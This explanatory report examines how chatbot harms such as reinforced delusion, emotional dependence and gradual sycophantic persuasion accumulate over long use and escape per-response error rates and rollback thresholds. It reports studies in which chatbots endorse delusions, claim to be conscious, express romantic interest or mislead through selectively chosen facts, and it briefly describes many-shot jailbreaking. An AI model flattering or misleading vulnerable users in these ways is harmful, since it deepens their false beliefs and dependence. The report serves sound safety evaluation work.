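# Chatbot harms that build up over long use, and why per-response error rates miss them

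## How chatbot errors are counted and how a count can trigger a rollback

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT can harm a person in one reply or over many. If a chatbot gives a suicidal user instructions for self-harm, almost anyone who reads that reply will see what is wrong with it. But suppose a man starts to think that the number plates on his street carry messages for him. For six weeks the chatbot calls the idea interesting, helps him keep a log of the plates and agrees that some of the patterns are hard to explain, and by the end he is certain the messages are real. A reader who saw only one of those replies would probably let it pass.

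Developers routinely count failures like the self-harm instructions. They score each reply separately, calculate the share that broke a rule, and compare that share between versions of a model. They have no equally settled way to count cases like that of the man with the number plates. Engineers who run ordinary web services decide in advance how much measured failure should make them withdraw a new version and bring back the old one. A chatbot operator could follow the same rule, but uncounted failures would not trigger a rollback.

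### Scoring one response at a time

In this report, a response is one chatbot reply to one user message. The per-response error rate is the share of scored responses that violate a policy. To measure this rate, a developer needs conversations to score, a written policy, and a person or automated system to apply the policy to each response.

For example, in the autumn of 2025 OpenAI introduced two new test sets in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), an update to the safety report that accompanies a model. One covers emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. The other covers mental health, meaning conversations in which the user shows signs of isolated delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that each set holds more than 1,000 conversations and that the company worked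 from detailed guides, reviewed by outside clinicians, to good and bad model behavior in such situations.

A judge model, which is a language model that scores another model's responses, then checks each response for anything the policy disallows. OpenAI calls the share of responses without a violation "not_unsafe", so one minus that score is the per-response error rate. Between the August 15 and October 3, 2025 versions of ChatGPT's default model, the error rate fell from 72.7% to 7.4% on mental health and from 49.3% to 2.4% on emotional reliance.

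OpenAI built the test sets around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The 72.7% figure is therefore not the chance that ChatGPT mishandled a troubled user that August. OpenAI also estimated the same update's effect on real traffic, using a somewhat different standard (full compliance with its guides). By that estimate, the rate of bad responses fell by 65% for mental health and about 80% for emotional reliance, compared with about 90% and 95% on the test sets.

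OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes the test conversations as typically very long, with bad replies from past models inserted in the earlier turns (a turn is one user message and the reply to it). But the judge in these standard tests scores only the final response, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains. The long history is meant to make that response harder to get right, and the score leaves out any effect the earlier replies might have had on a real user.

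OpenAI has since gone further. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced tests that simulate extended conversations. A simulated user reacts to what the model writes, so the conversation can develop differently with each model, and the judge scores every response. OpenAI then reports the share of all these responses that broke no policy, so a conversation with one violation in fifty responses adds forty-nine passes and one failure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports the metric under a new name, "safe", but it is still a share of messages.

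A developer can also estimate error rates from real conversations. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model of July 2026, OpenAI sampled past conversations between users and the older GPT-5.5, had the new model rewrite the last response in each, and labeled the results automatically. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast that disallowed mental health responses would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%, or about two in 10,000. In the simulated mental health conversations, the same model broke policy in 0.9% of its messages, dozens of times as often. Both figures can be correct, because an error rate depends on the conversations scored as well as the model, and it means little without a description of those conversations.

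A more basic objection applies to all of these scores. In *GPT 5.5*, a review of that model's system card, the blogger thezvi argued that OpenAI's mental health measures only establish whether the model violated the policy, when what matters is whether the response helped or harmed the user. The two tests give nearly the same result for self-harm instructions, but six weeks of mild agreement can harm a user without any response violating the policy.

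### Error budgets and rollbacks

Site reliability engineering is the discipline of keeping large online services running, and it is associated above all with Google. Its engineers decide how much failure they will accept over a set period and treat that amount as an "error budget" that a team can spend. They accept some failure because, past a certain point, each further gain in reliability costs a great deal and users cannot notice it, since their own phones and networks fail more often than the service does.

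In Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter from the company's book on the subject, the procedure starts with an indicator, typically the share of requests that the service answers successfully. Product managers set a target for the indicator, which engineers call a service level objective in Google's *Implementing SLOs*. A monitoring system, which both sides accept as neutral, does the measuring. The number of failures the team may spend is then

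allowed failures = (1 − target) × number of requests.

A 99.9% success target allows 1,000 failures in 1,000,000 requests (0.001 × 1,000,000). A faulty release that fails 400 requests in an afternoon uses 40% of this error budget.

Developers may keep releasing new versions as long as some budget remains. Once it is gone, releases stop and the engineers work on reliability instead. Google also mentions less abrupt policies, such as slowing releases down or rolling them back when the budget is nearly used up. The rules are agreed beforehand to avoid an argument later, because developers want to ship, reliability engineers want fewer changes, and without an agreed number the result depends on who negotiates better. Google acknowledges that the arrangement works only if the reliability engineers have the authority to stop a launch.

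The obvious way to apply this to a chatbot is to replace "request" with "response" and "succeeds" with "violates no policy". In a rollback, the operator returns users to the previous model version. OpenAI did this in April 2025 after an update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic, meaning prone to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. A rollback threshold is a value, fixed in advance, at which the operator rolls back. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 addendum describes a looser response to bad measurements in live use, which is to decide whether further mitigations are needed, such as routing conversations to safer models.

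Even leaving aside long-run harm, the analogy with server errors is weak in one respect. Servers log their errors directly, but a judge has to decide whether a response violates policy, and judges make mistakes. With the same 99.9% target and million responses, a judge model that wrongly flags one acceptable response in 1,000 will produce about 1,000 false alarms, using up the entire error budget even if there are no real violations. OpenAI draws a related comparison to medical testing, where even a very accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A stricter standard for flagging reduces false alarms, but the judge then misses more real violations. Calibrating the judge against experts doesn't fully solve the problem, because the clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

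Scores can also change for reasons that have little to do with users. On the simulated mental health conversations, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a score of 0.981 in April 2026 and 0.820 in July. That would be a rise in the error rate from 1.9% to 18%, enough to exceed almost any error budget. OpenAI cautions that its policies, judges and test sets change over time, and that it scores the latest versions of older models. Three other models had the same scores in both tables, so a change to GPT-5.5 seems likelier than a change to the test or judge, though OpenAI may have carried the older figures forward. Anyone who wanted to use this score to trigger a rollback would first have to keep the test and the judge fixed.

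Google's engineers recognize that the same number of errors can do different amounts of damage. Their example is an app for managing contacts. If profile pictures sometimes fail to load, the problem is annoying and should be fixed soon, but if the app shows one user's private contacts to another, the whole service should be taken down. They still count requests because, for many services, the share of successful requests reflects users' experience reasonably well. It is much less clear whether the share of acceptable responses reflects what happens to a chatbot's users.

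### Larger units than the response

Counting harm that builds up requires units larger than a response. Suppose the man with the number plates sends 20 messages a day, split between two conversations, five days a week for six weeks.

| Unit | Meaning | Count in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Response | One reply by the chatbot to one user message | 600 |
| Session | One continuous conversation between a user and a chatbot, of any number of turns | 60 |
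| User-week | One user active in one week | 6 |
| Trajectory | The whole sequence of one user's turns and sessions over days, weeks or months | 1 |

If the judge finds nothing disallowed in any of the 600 responses, the operator counts all 600 as successes. The man has suffered a trajectory-level harm, which comes from a sequence of responses to one person and can occur even when no single response breaks a rule.

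Three harms of this kind have drawn the most concern. The first is reinforced delusion, in which the chatbot agrees with a false belief and elaborates on it until the user holds it more firmly. The second is emotional dependence, in which a person feels a need for the chatbot and distress when separated from it. The third is gradual persuasion, in which repeated conversations shift what someone believes or decides by steps too small to stand out in any one conversation. The evidence for the three differs a good deal in kind and strength.

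OpenAI recognizes that risk can stretch over time, and its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that carry safety-relevant facts from one conversation into later ones, so that a request that looks harmless alone can be read alongside earlier warning signs. That work covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others. It addresses a somewhat different problem from trajectory-level harm, because the *user's* intent is spread over many messages but the failure is still one identifiable response, such as one that gives a dangerous detail. When the failure itself is spread over many responses, giving the judge better context does not necessarily let it mark any one of them as wrong.

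Counting by user-week can show an operator harms that per-response rates miss. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI, or more than 900 million user-weeks every week. If a new model version did lasting harm in one user-week out of 10,000 (a hypothetical rate), there would be more than 90,000 cases a week. OpenAI already publishes some estimates per weekly user as well as per message, but these cover everyone who shows signs of distress or attachment, including people who were already in that state before using the chatbot. A budget for a model version would have to count only the people the chatbot made worse.

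An operator can count harms like these against an error budget only if it measures the right thing soon enough. Measuring soon enough may prove as hard as choosing what to measure. A failed web request is visible within seconds, while the number-plate case took six weeks to develop. OpenAI's August and October 2025 versions were seven weeks apart, and the company published its safety report on GPT-5.1 less than six weeks after the October version. On that schedule, an operator may already have replaced the version that produced such a case by the time the case can be counted.

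## Why equal error rates can hide very different harm

Two versions of a chatbot can have the same per-response error rate even though one does far more damage, because the rate is an average over responses and doesn't measure harm to people. This would be true even if an operator could score every response immediately. The bad responses may all go to a few users. Some users may also talk to the chatbot so much that a tiny error rate becomes a large risk for them. And sometimes the damage comes from responses that a judge would pass.

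### Errors that fall on a few people

Suppose 1,000 people each receive 1,000 responses, and 1,000 of those million responses are bad. The error rate is 0.1% whether everyone received one bad response or ten people received 100 each and the other 990 received none. The operator calculates the rate from the total number of bad responses, which doesn't show who received them.

In symbols, if person i receives nᵢ responses, of which bᵢ are bad, then

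error rate = Σbᵢ / Σnᵢ, but total harm = Σh(bᵢ),

where h(b) is the harm that b bad responses do to one person. The operator can read the harm off the error count only if h is a straight line, so that the hundredth bad response hurts as much as the first.

That is unlikely for either kind of failure in the previous section. One set of self-harm instructions may be enough to kill someone, and repeating it 99 times adds little, so the errors do more harm if they reach 1,000 people than if they reach ten. With delusions, the errors are probably worse when concentrated on fewer people. A man who hears once that his theory about number plates is interesting will most likely forget it. If lasting harm took 20 such replies (an invented number), the errors would harm nobody when spread evenly over 1,000 people, but would harm all ten when concentrated on ten.

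Chatbot use is uneven enough for this to matter. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) used automatic classifiers and found very little emotional content in most conversations, but a handful of users showed strong emotional cues in a large fraction of their chats. These cues are not errors, and the study could not establish whether the model or events in people's lives led some users to show more of them over time. Still, if a new version became worse at emotional conversations, those few users would receive many of the extra bad responses.

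The risk of harm also varies by topic. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, from one week in December 2025, for their potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. It found moderate or severe potential in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use. If such a chatbot attracted more programmers, its overall rate would fall without any improvement for people asking about relationships.

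### What OpenAI's figures imply about flagged users

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of the share of weekly users and the share of messages that show certain signs of trouble. Comparing the two shares gives a rough idea of how concentrated these messages are among users.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Implied flagged messages per flagged user per week |
|---|---|---|---|
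| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | about 3.6 |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 5 |

The last column is a calculation from the other two, and it needs the number of messages that an average user sends. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, a summary of research from Harvard, Duke and OpenAI, gives over 2.5 billion messages a day and over 700 million weekly users for mid-2025. That is about 25 messages per user-week. Then

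flagged messages per flagged user = (share of messages ÷ share of users) × messages per user,

which for psychosis or mania is (0.01 ÷ 0.07) × 25, or about 3.6. The calculation assumes that the flagged messages come from the flagged users. Rounding also matters a lot with numbers this small. A published 0.01% could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%, so the true figure for psychosis or mania may be as low as 1.7 or as high as 5.8. For attachment, the range is about 4 to 6.

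Even so, if flagged users write about as much as everyone else, only one in seven of their messages shows signs of psychosis or mania, so a message picked at random would usually show none. The figure of 3.6 is also an average, and it has the same weakness as the error rate. A hundred users could average 3.6 flagged messages if 90 of them had one each and the other ten, whom an operator would most want to find, had 27 each.

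The same division doesn't work for OpenAI's suicide figures. The user figure, 0.15%, covers people whose conversations include *explicit* indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The message figure, 0.05%, also counts *implicit* indicators and suicidal thoughts. Dividing the number of messages by the number of users would give about eight messages per user, but some of those messages would come from people the user figure leaves out.

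Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* calculated that, of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time, 560,000 showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million showed signs of heightened attachment. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* now puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 1 billion. If the shares of users showing these signs have not changed, the two groups would number at least 700,000 and 1.5 million. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

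These figures include people who were already unwell, so they don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Platformer reports that nearly a quarter of Americans experience a mental illness each year, and that 12.6% of those aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024.

A large amount of new harm could be hard to detect. If a bad update raised the share of users with signs of psychosis or mania from 0.07% to 0.08%, that would be 100,000 more people a week among a billion users. OpenAI warns that, for conditions this rare, small changes in measurement can shift the results significantly, and classifiers for rare events also make many errors. An operator could therefore easily mistake the increase for noise.

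### Risk that grows with use

An error rate is also silent about how many responses each person receives. If every response has probability p of being bad, independently of the others, then a person gets through n responses without a bad one with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. So

chance of at least one bad response = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each response has a 0.1% chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 2% over 20 responses. For the man with the number plates, who received 600 responses, it would be 45%, and over 1,000 responses it is 63%. An average user, sending 25 messages a week, reaches 1,000 responses in 40 weeks.

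People also tend to use the product more as they get used to it. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), users send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start. If someone went from 100 messages a month to 150, their monthly risk would rise from 9.5% to 14% with the same model and error rate.

But independent errors are a poor explanation for harm that builds up. If errors were independent in the group of 1,000 people with 1,000 responses each, about 368 people would get no bad responses, 368 would get one, 184 would get two and 80 would get three or more. A particular person would have about a one in nine million chance of getting ten or more. If an operator finds a user with 100 bad responses, something about the user or the conversation made errors more likely.

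One candidate is the conversation itself. A chatbot normally rereads the earlier turns before it writes the next response, so its past replies help to shape its future ones. Statisticians handle this kind of risk with a hazard, here written pₜ: the probability that response t is bad, given that none of the earlier ones was. The formula becomes

chance of at least one bad response = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

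The table compares three invented models. The first has a constant hazard of 0.1%. The second has a hazard of 0.01% for the first 50 turns and 0.19% after that. The third has a hazard of 0.19% for the first 50 turns and 0.01% after that.

| Hazard | At least one bad response in 10 turns | In 100 turns | In 200 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.0% | 9.5% | 18% |
| Rising after turn 50 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 25% |
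| Falling after turn 50 | 1.9% | 9.5% | 10% |

All three models have the same average hazard over 100 turns, so a tester who ran conversations of that length would find them equally safe. A tester who stopped at ten turns would prefer the model with the rising hazard, even though it is the worst of the three for anyone who talks to it for long.

Measured hazards do vary in this way, at least on artificial tasks. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) had models choose repeatedly, over about 20 simulated minutes, whether to keep waiting or to eat. GPT-4o-mini's hazard of giving in stayed low and nearly flat. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite mostly gave in during the first two or three minutes, while Llama 3.1 8B's hazard peaked early and rose again after minute 14. These are small or old models playing a game, so the shapes of their hazards are weak evidence about current chatbots,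 but they are a good reason not to assume one constant p.

*Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025), which tracked how long models kept their answers consistent under adversarial questioning, also found that the risk of failure changed over a conversation. Abrupt shifts greatly increased the risk, while gradual changes of topic were associated with a lower risk. This finding is no reassurance about slow harms, because a chatbot that agrees with the man about his number plates for six weeks is also being consistent.

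*TRACE* (2026) puts an upper limit on the risk without assuming anything about how errors depend on history. It uses the union bound, a standard result in probability, under which the chance of at least one unsafe response is never more than the sum of the chances at each turn. *TRACE* concludes that small risks can accumulate over a long interaction, which is true, but an upper limit does not establish that they do. For 1,000 turns at an error rate of 0.1%, the limit is 100%, and the group of 1,000 people reaches it only if everyone receives exactly one bad response. At the same error rate, 632 people receive at least one if errors are independent, and ten do if errors come in runs of 100.

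### Harm without a bad response

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a chatbot can lead someone to a confident false belief without ever writing anything false, so there are no false statements to count.

The simulated user is unsure which of two claims is true, for instance whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the simulation, the claim corresponding to "safe" is true. In each round, she voices support for one claim, with a probability equal to her current belief in it. The chatbot then draws two relevant facts, such as news headlines, and passes one on. Each fact has a 60% chance of supporting the true claim and a 40% chance of supporting the false one, as a headline about a rare allergic reaction might. An impartial chatbot picks one of the two facts at random,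 while a sycophantic one picks the fact that better supports the opinion she just voiced. She assumes the chatbot is impartial and updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to learn from evidence.

The harm comes from how the chatbot chooses between its two facts. An impartial chatbot passes on a misleading fact 40% of the time. When the user has just voiced the false view, a sycophantic one can do so whenever at least one of the two facts is misleading, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). Most of the facts she sees would then support the false claim. Each fact changes her odds by a factor of 1.5, so if she starts undecided, she needs twelve more misleading facts than accurate ones to become 99% sure of the false claim. If she kept voicing the false view, that would take about 43 rounds on average.

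In practice her opinion wavers, and many simulated users end up believing the truth. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted those in which the user at any point became 99% sure of the false claim. This happened less often with the strictly factual chatbot than with one that could make things up, but still significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot, even when only one response in ten was sycophantic.

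A fact-checker would pass every response in these conversations, so the measured error rate would be zero. The result shows that a chatbot can mislead even a careful person without writing anything false. It proves only that this is possible, since real people aren't ideal reasoners and real beliefs rarely come down to two options.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) argues that when a chatbot supplies only cases that fit a person's theory, each case makes the person more confident without adding information about whether the theory is right. It also argues that across many users, beliefs would on average get no closer to the truth, although an individual user could become much surer of a mistake.

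Real conversations are usually less subtle than this. In Claude conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, Sharma and colleagues found that sycophantic validation was the most common mechanism and outright fabrication was rare. As in the simulation, invented facts were not the main problem. But some of the validation was crude, with the chatbot writing "CONFIRMED" in reply to stories of persecution, and a competent judge should catch that in a single response.

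### Whether a judge who reads the whole history would solve the problem

A developer could reply that this calls for better judges. A response that looks fine alone may be plainly wrong to someone who has read the previous six weeks of conversation, so the judge should read them too. There is good evidence that context changes scores.

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to health and finance questions. A judge model scored each answer's safety on a seven-point scale, once for a generic user and once with a particular user's profile. For highly vulnerable users, the same answers scored 5 ("safe") without the profile and 3 ("somewhat unsafe") with it. The gap remained even when the question itself included as many as five facts about the user, so the judge needed more information than people are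 likely to volunteer. The researchers did not validate the judge against human experts, so the exact scores deserve some caution, but the drop appeared with all three models and in both subjects.

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an organization suspended its chatbot for people with eating disorders after users reported that it repeatedly advised them to lose weight, restrict calories and weigh themselves often. Many doctors give similar advice to other patients. Any judge who knew who the users were could have marked each response as harmful on its own.

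Context also helps when the warning signs are in the conversation itself. When OpenAI trained ChatGPT to take earlier signs of danger into account, safe responses in its tests of long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Such a test is only possible if the grader also considers the earlier turns when judging the last one.

So the objection is right about much of the harm that seemed to involve no countable errors. Some responses were bad all along, but the judge lacked the information to see it. Selective truth is still hard to detect even with the full transcript, because the transcript doesn't contain the facts the chatbot left out. In a similar test, Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and uses the whole conversation to estimate how sycophantic it is. Such users reached false certainty much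 less often. But when at least 20% of the factual chatbot's responses were sycophantic, they still did so significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot.

A judge has an advantage over that user when it already has the correct answer, for example that number plates do not carry secret messages. It lacks that advantage when the question is whether a user's boss is plotting against her. In the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, potential distortions were most often about other people's states of mind.

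Suppose, though, that the judge scores the number-plate case correctly, using all six weeks of conversation, and marks every response from the start of the fourth week as a failure to challenge the belief. That turns 300 successes into 300 failures. (Another reasonable judge might start in the second week and count 500.) Among a million responses, 300 failures add 0.03 percentage points to the error rate. An operator who saw only that increase could not tell whether 300 people had each received one careless reply or one man had grown more delusional over three weeks. Better scoring doesn't show how concentrated the failures are. It doesn't account for exposure either, because correct scores for turns 4 and 400 enter the same average, and the operator still has to work out separately how many turns each person goes through.

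Scoring whole conversations instead of responses helps with some of this, but it misses patterns across one person's conversations. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential to distort beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, which they calculate would be about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. They examined each conversation in isolation, so those 76,000 could come from 76,000 people or from a much smaller group who come back several times a day.

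## How model behavior changes as a conversation grows longer

The man with the number plates could ask his chatbot the same question on the first day and in the sixth week and get two quite different answers from the same model. The model's input includes the earlier conversation as well as his question, and the chatbot wrote much of that conversation. The earlier text can make the next answer safer or more dangerous, depending on the model, what the text contains and possibly how long it is.

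### What the model reads before it replies

A language model writes by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from the preceding text. Its context window is the most text it can take in at once. According to *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026), the original ChatGPT had a window of 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words, so it lost the start of a conversation after a handful of exchanges. Some current models can take in more than a million tokens, easily enough for all 600 of the man's exchanges if he had kept them in one conversation.

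A new session normally starts with an empty window. Several chatbots now have a memory feature that stores details from earlier sessions and adds them to the window in later ones. Before this user types anything in a fourth-week session, the window might therefore already contain a note that he keeps a log of number plates.

Models also pick up patterns from the text in their context window and continue them, even though their internal settings stay fixed after training. Researchers call this in-context learning. It lets a user get short answers without asking for them every time, but it can also lead a model to keep treating number plates as messages after forty replies that have done so. The effect can be strong enough for attackers to exploit. In "many-shot jailbreaking", an attacker fills the window with examples of a model doing something forbidden, and the more examples there are, the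 more likely the model is to do it too.

Nicholls and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism may weaken a model's safeguards even when the user does not intend it. This is a plausible extension of a well-established effect, but experiments so far only partly support it.

### One history given to five models

Nicholls and colleagues gave several models the same conversation history to isolate its effect. To create it, one of the researchers played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man, in a conversation with GPT-5 Instant. Over 116 turns, Lee became convinced that he was living in a computer simulation. The chatbot took a name, claimed to be conscious and helped him log evidence for this belief.

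The researchers then gave this transcript to five other models as if it were their own conversation, followed by a test message, such as Lee's proposal to stop his psychiatric medication. Each model answered twelve such messages under three conditions: with no history, after the first 50 turns, and after all 116. Human raters, who did not know which model wrote each reply, scored risky behaviors (such as accepting the delusion or adding to it) and safe ones (such as challenging it or suggesting outside help) from 0 to 3.

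GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116. With no history it denied being conscious, and after the full history it called itself an emergent mind. Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 0.90 to 2.08. Grok 4.1 Fast already scored 1.65 with no history, so it had less room to get worse.

The safety scores of GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.5 rose as the conversation grew longer, and GPT-5.2's risk score fell from 0.33 to 0.04 over the first 50 turns. Without the history, GPT-5.2 tended to read a strange message as philosophy or metaphor, but the history gave it reason to treat the same message as a symptom. In one reply, it quoted Lee's earlier remark that the chatbot was the only thing he was still certain of and called the remark a red flag. A long history gives a model evidence about the user as well as a pattern to continue, and these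 models used it very differently.

A hazard can therefore realistically rise or fall as a conversation grows longer. A tester who tried only opening messages would have correctly ranked GPT-4o below GPT-5.2 but badly underestimated the gap between their risk scores, which was 0.44 with no history and 1.46 after 50 turns.

The study used only one fictional user and one transcript, and it took a single reply from each model in each condition. When the researchers generated five more replies in each of two cases, the replies were largely consistent. The improvement may also have limits. Claude's safety score fell from 2.79 after 50 turns to 2.47 after 116, and a few of its late replies reasoned as if the delusion were true. In one, it warned Lee against gathering followers while assuring him that his log of evidence was real.

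### Real histories, replayed one message at a time

Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) built their test, *DelusionEval*, from the real conversations of 18 people who reported delusions or other psychological harm connected with chatbot use. The conversations contain 391,562 messages, and GPT-4o wrote most of the chatbot messages. The researchers split the conversations into windows of up to 20 messages and kept those that most clearly showed one of 16 behaviors, which left 589 different histories.

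The test replays each history one user message at a time. At each message, the model under test receives the transcript so far and writes a reply. The test then replaces that reply with the original chatbot's and moves on to the next user message, so a window with ten user messages produces ten scored replies. A judge model, GPT-5.1, rates how strongly each reply shows the behavior, and a cutoff turns the rating into a yes or no.

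Five of the 16 behaviors are forms of sycophancy, such as telling users that their ideas have grand significance. Four concern delusions, three concern the relationship with the user, and two involve facilitating violence or self-harm. The remaining two, discouraging violence and discouraging self-harm, are desirable. The table gives the percentage of scored replies that showed each of four behaviors.

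| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Misrepresented itself as sentient | Expressed romantic interest | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots (mostly GPT-4o) | 85.4 | 81.1 | 90.8 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4o, run again | 36.7 | 45.4 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 13.9 | 21.1 | 70.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9 | 24.2 | 10.7 | 52.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 27.3 | 31.1 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 50.2 | 59.2 | 37.4 |
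| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 66.2 | 71.9 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0 | 10.9 | 10.7 | 5.7 |

The figures for the original chatbots are high partly because the researchers chose windows in which the behavior had occurred. This selection probably explains much of the drop when they reran GPT-4o on the same histories. The replay also leaves out factors that may have mattered, such as memory, hidden instructions from the developer and the exact version of GPT-4o.

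Newer and larger models were not reliably better. The combined rate of the four delusion-related behaviors rose from 32.3% in GPT-4 Turbo to about 50% in GPT-4o, then fell to 15.6% in GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed romantic interest about three times as often as the smaller Haiku 4.5. Giving GPT-5.4 more time to reason before answering made no clear difference. Qwen3.5-9B rarely endorsed a delusion and never facilitated self-harm, but it almost never discouraged self-harm either. An error rate based only on harmful statements would make it look like one of the safest models tested.

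To test the effect of conversation length, Moore and colleagues added up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation before each window and reran GPT-5.4. When users had expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate at which the model failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% with 350 extra messages. Across the broader categories, each additional 100 messages was associated with about 6 percentage points more relationship behavior, 4 points more delusional behavior and 4 points less discouragement of harm. Sycophancy and facilitating harm showed no clear change.

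The regression behind those last estimates also controlled for how often the chatbot's earlier replies had shown the same behavior, so imitation of those replies doesn't seem to explain the whole effect. The rest comes from either length itself or something else in the added messages.

The rise in self-harm failures is less certain than the two percentages make it look, because it is based on 40 windows from six people. The 30.0% comes from all the windows, while the other percentage comes only from those with 350 messages before them. People who had already exchanged that many messages may have been having harder conversations. Moore and colleagues repeated the analysis with a fixed set of windows for two other measures, delusional behavior and discouraging violence.

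The judge is also only moderately accurate. In earlier checks, GPT-5.1 agreed with the majority of human raters about 80% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.509, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper's main text gives a slightly higher kappa of 0.566. If the judge made the same mistakes at every conversation length, they would distort the measured level of failure more than the trend. But the judge also reads the preceding messages, so its accuracy could change as the conversation grows longer.

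Conversation history made GPT-5.2 safer in one study and GPT-5.4 less safe in the other, probably because the extra messages added different amounts of new information. Lee's first 50 turns showed that he was unwell, which GPT-5.2 could not have inferred from a single message. In *DelusionEval*, GPT-5.4 usually had part of the troubled exchange in its context already, so 350 more messages may have added a lot of length and little new information. If so, a model could become safer over the first few dozen turns and less safe over the next few hundred, though neither study tested this.

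### Letting the conversation run

In a replay, a model never continues from its own replies. If it challenges the user's belief at the third message, the transcript it receives at the fourth still shows the chatbot agreeing. A good model may therefore be tested on a conversation it would never have produced, and if the model is bad, its mistakes can't build on one another. Researchers can avoid both problems by having a second model play the user and letting the conversation develop.

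In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (*Nature Medicine*), Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested nine chatbots with 30 simulated users. Their method, SIM-VAIL, creates these users by combining each of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with each of six things a user might want, such as having a belief confirmed or getting help with a risky plan. Each simulated user talked to each chatbot three times, for a total of 810 conversations.

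The preprint *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (2026) simulates interactions in which a reply that would help most people makes a particular person's problem worse. It gives the example of someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder who asks a chatbot for reassurance about contamination. The chatbot provides it, the person feels better for a while, and the relief makes them more likely to ask again. Each reassuring reply could pass a safety check on its own.

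Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated the users. Each conversation ended after ten turns, or sooner if the simulated user judged that it had produced a safety failure. The same model then scored each exchange separately from 1 to 10 for concerning behavior. On average, scores rose as conversations went on, and they rose faster for users with mania or psychosis than for the others. Individual conversations varied. Some stayed safe throughout, some got worse gradually, some went wrong early and stayed that way, and some recovered.

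Twenty-seven doctors rated a sample of the exchanges. The judge's scores correlated with an individual doctor's at 0.49, while two doctors' scores for the same exchanges correlated at 0.41. The judge was therefore about as reliable as a second doctor, but this is a modest standard because the doctors often disagreed with each other.

The rise over ten turns doesn't clearly show that length makes a chatbot's replies worse, because the simulated users had instructions to steer the chatbot toward a failure and adjusted their approach as they went. Replies might be worse at turn eight because the conversation is long, or because the user is pushing harder than at turn two.

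Weilnhammer and colleagues partly separated these explanations by changing one message at a time. In 482 conversations, they went back to the first reply that scored 7 or more. When they replaced the user message before it with a calmer version, the chatbot's new reply was much less concerning. When they replaced the bad reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue, the chatbot's next reply also improved. This improvement was modest, about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale, but it lasted through all five later turns they tested, with no clear sign of fading. Judging by the test statistics, changing the user's message affected the next reply about four times as strongly as changing the chatbot's reply did.

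This is direct evidence that one reply can alter later replies. But it doesn't establish that the model was staying consistent with itself. The simulated user also responded to the safer reply, so some of the improvement may have come from the user's new message.

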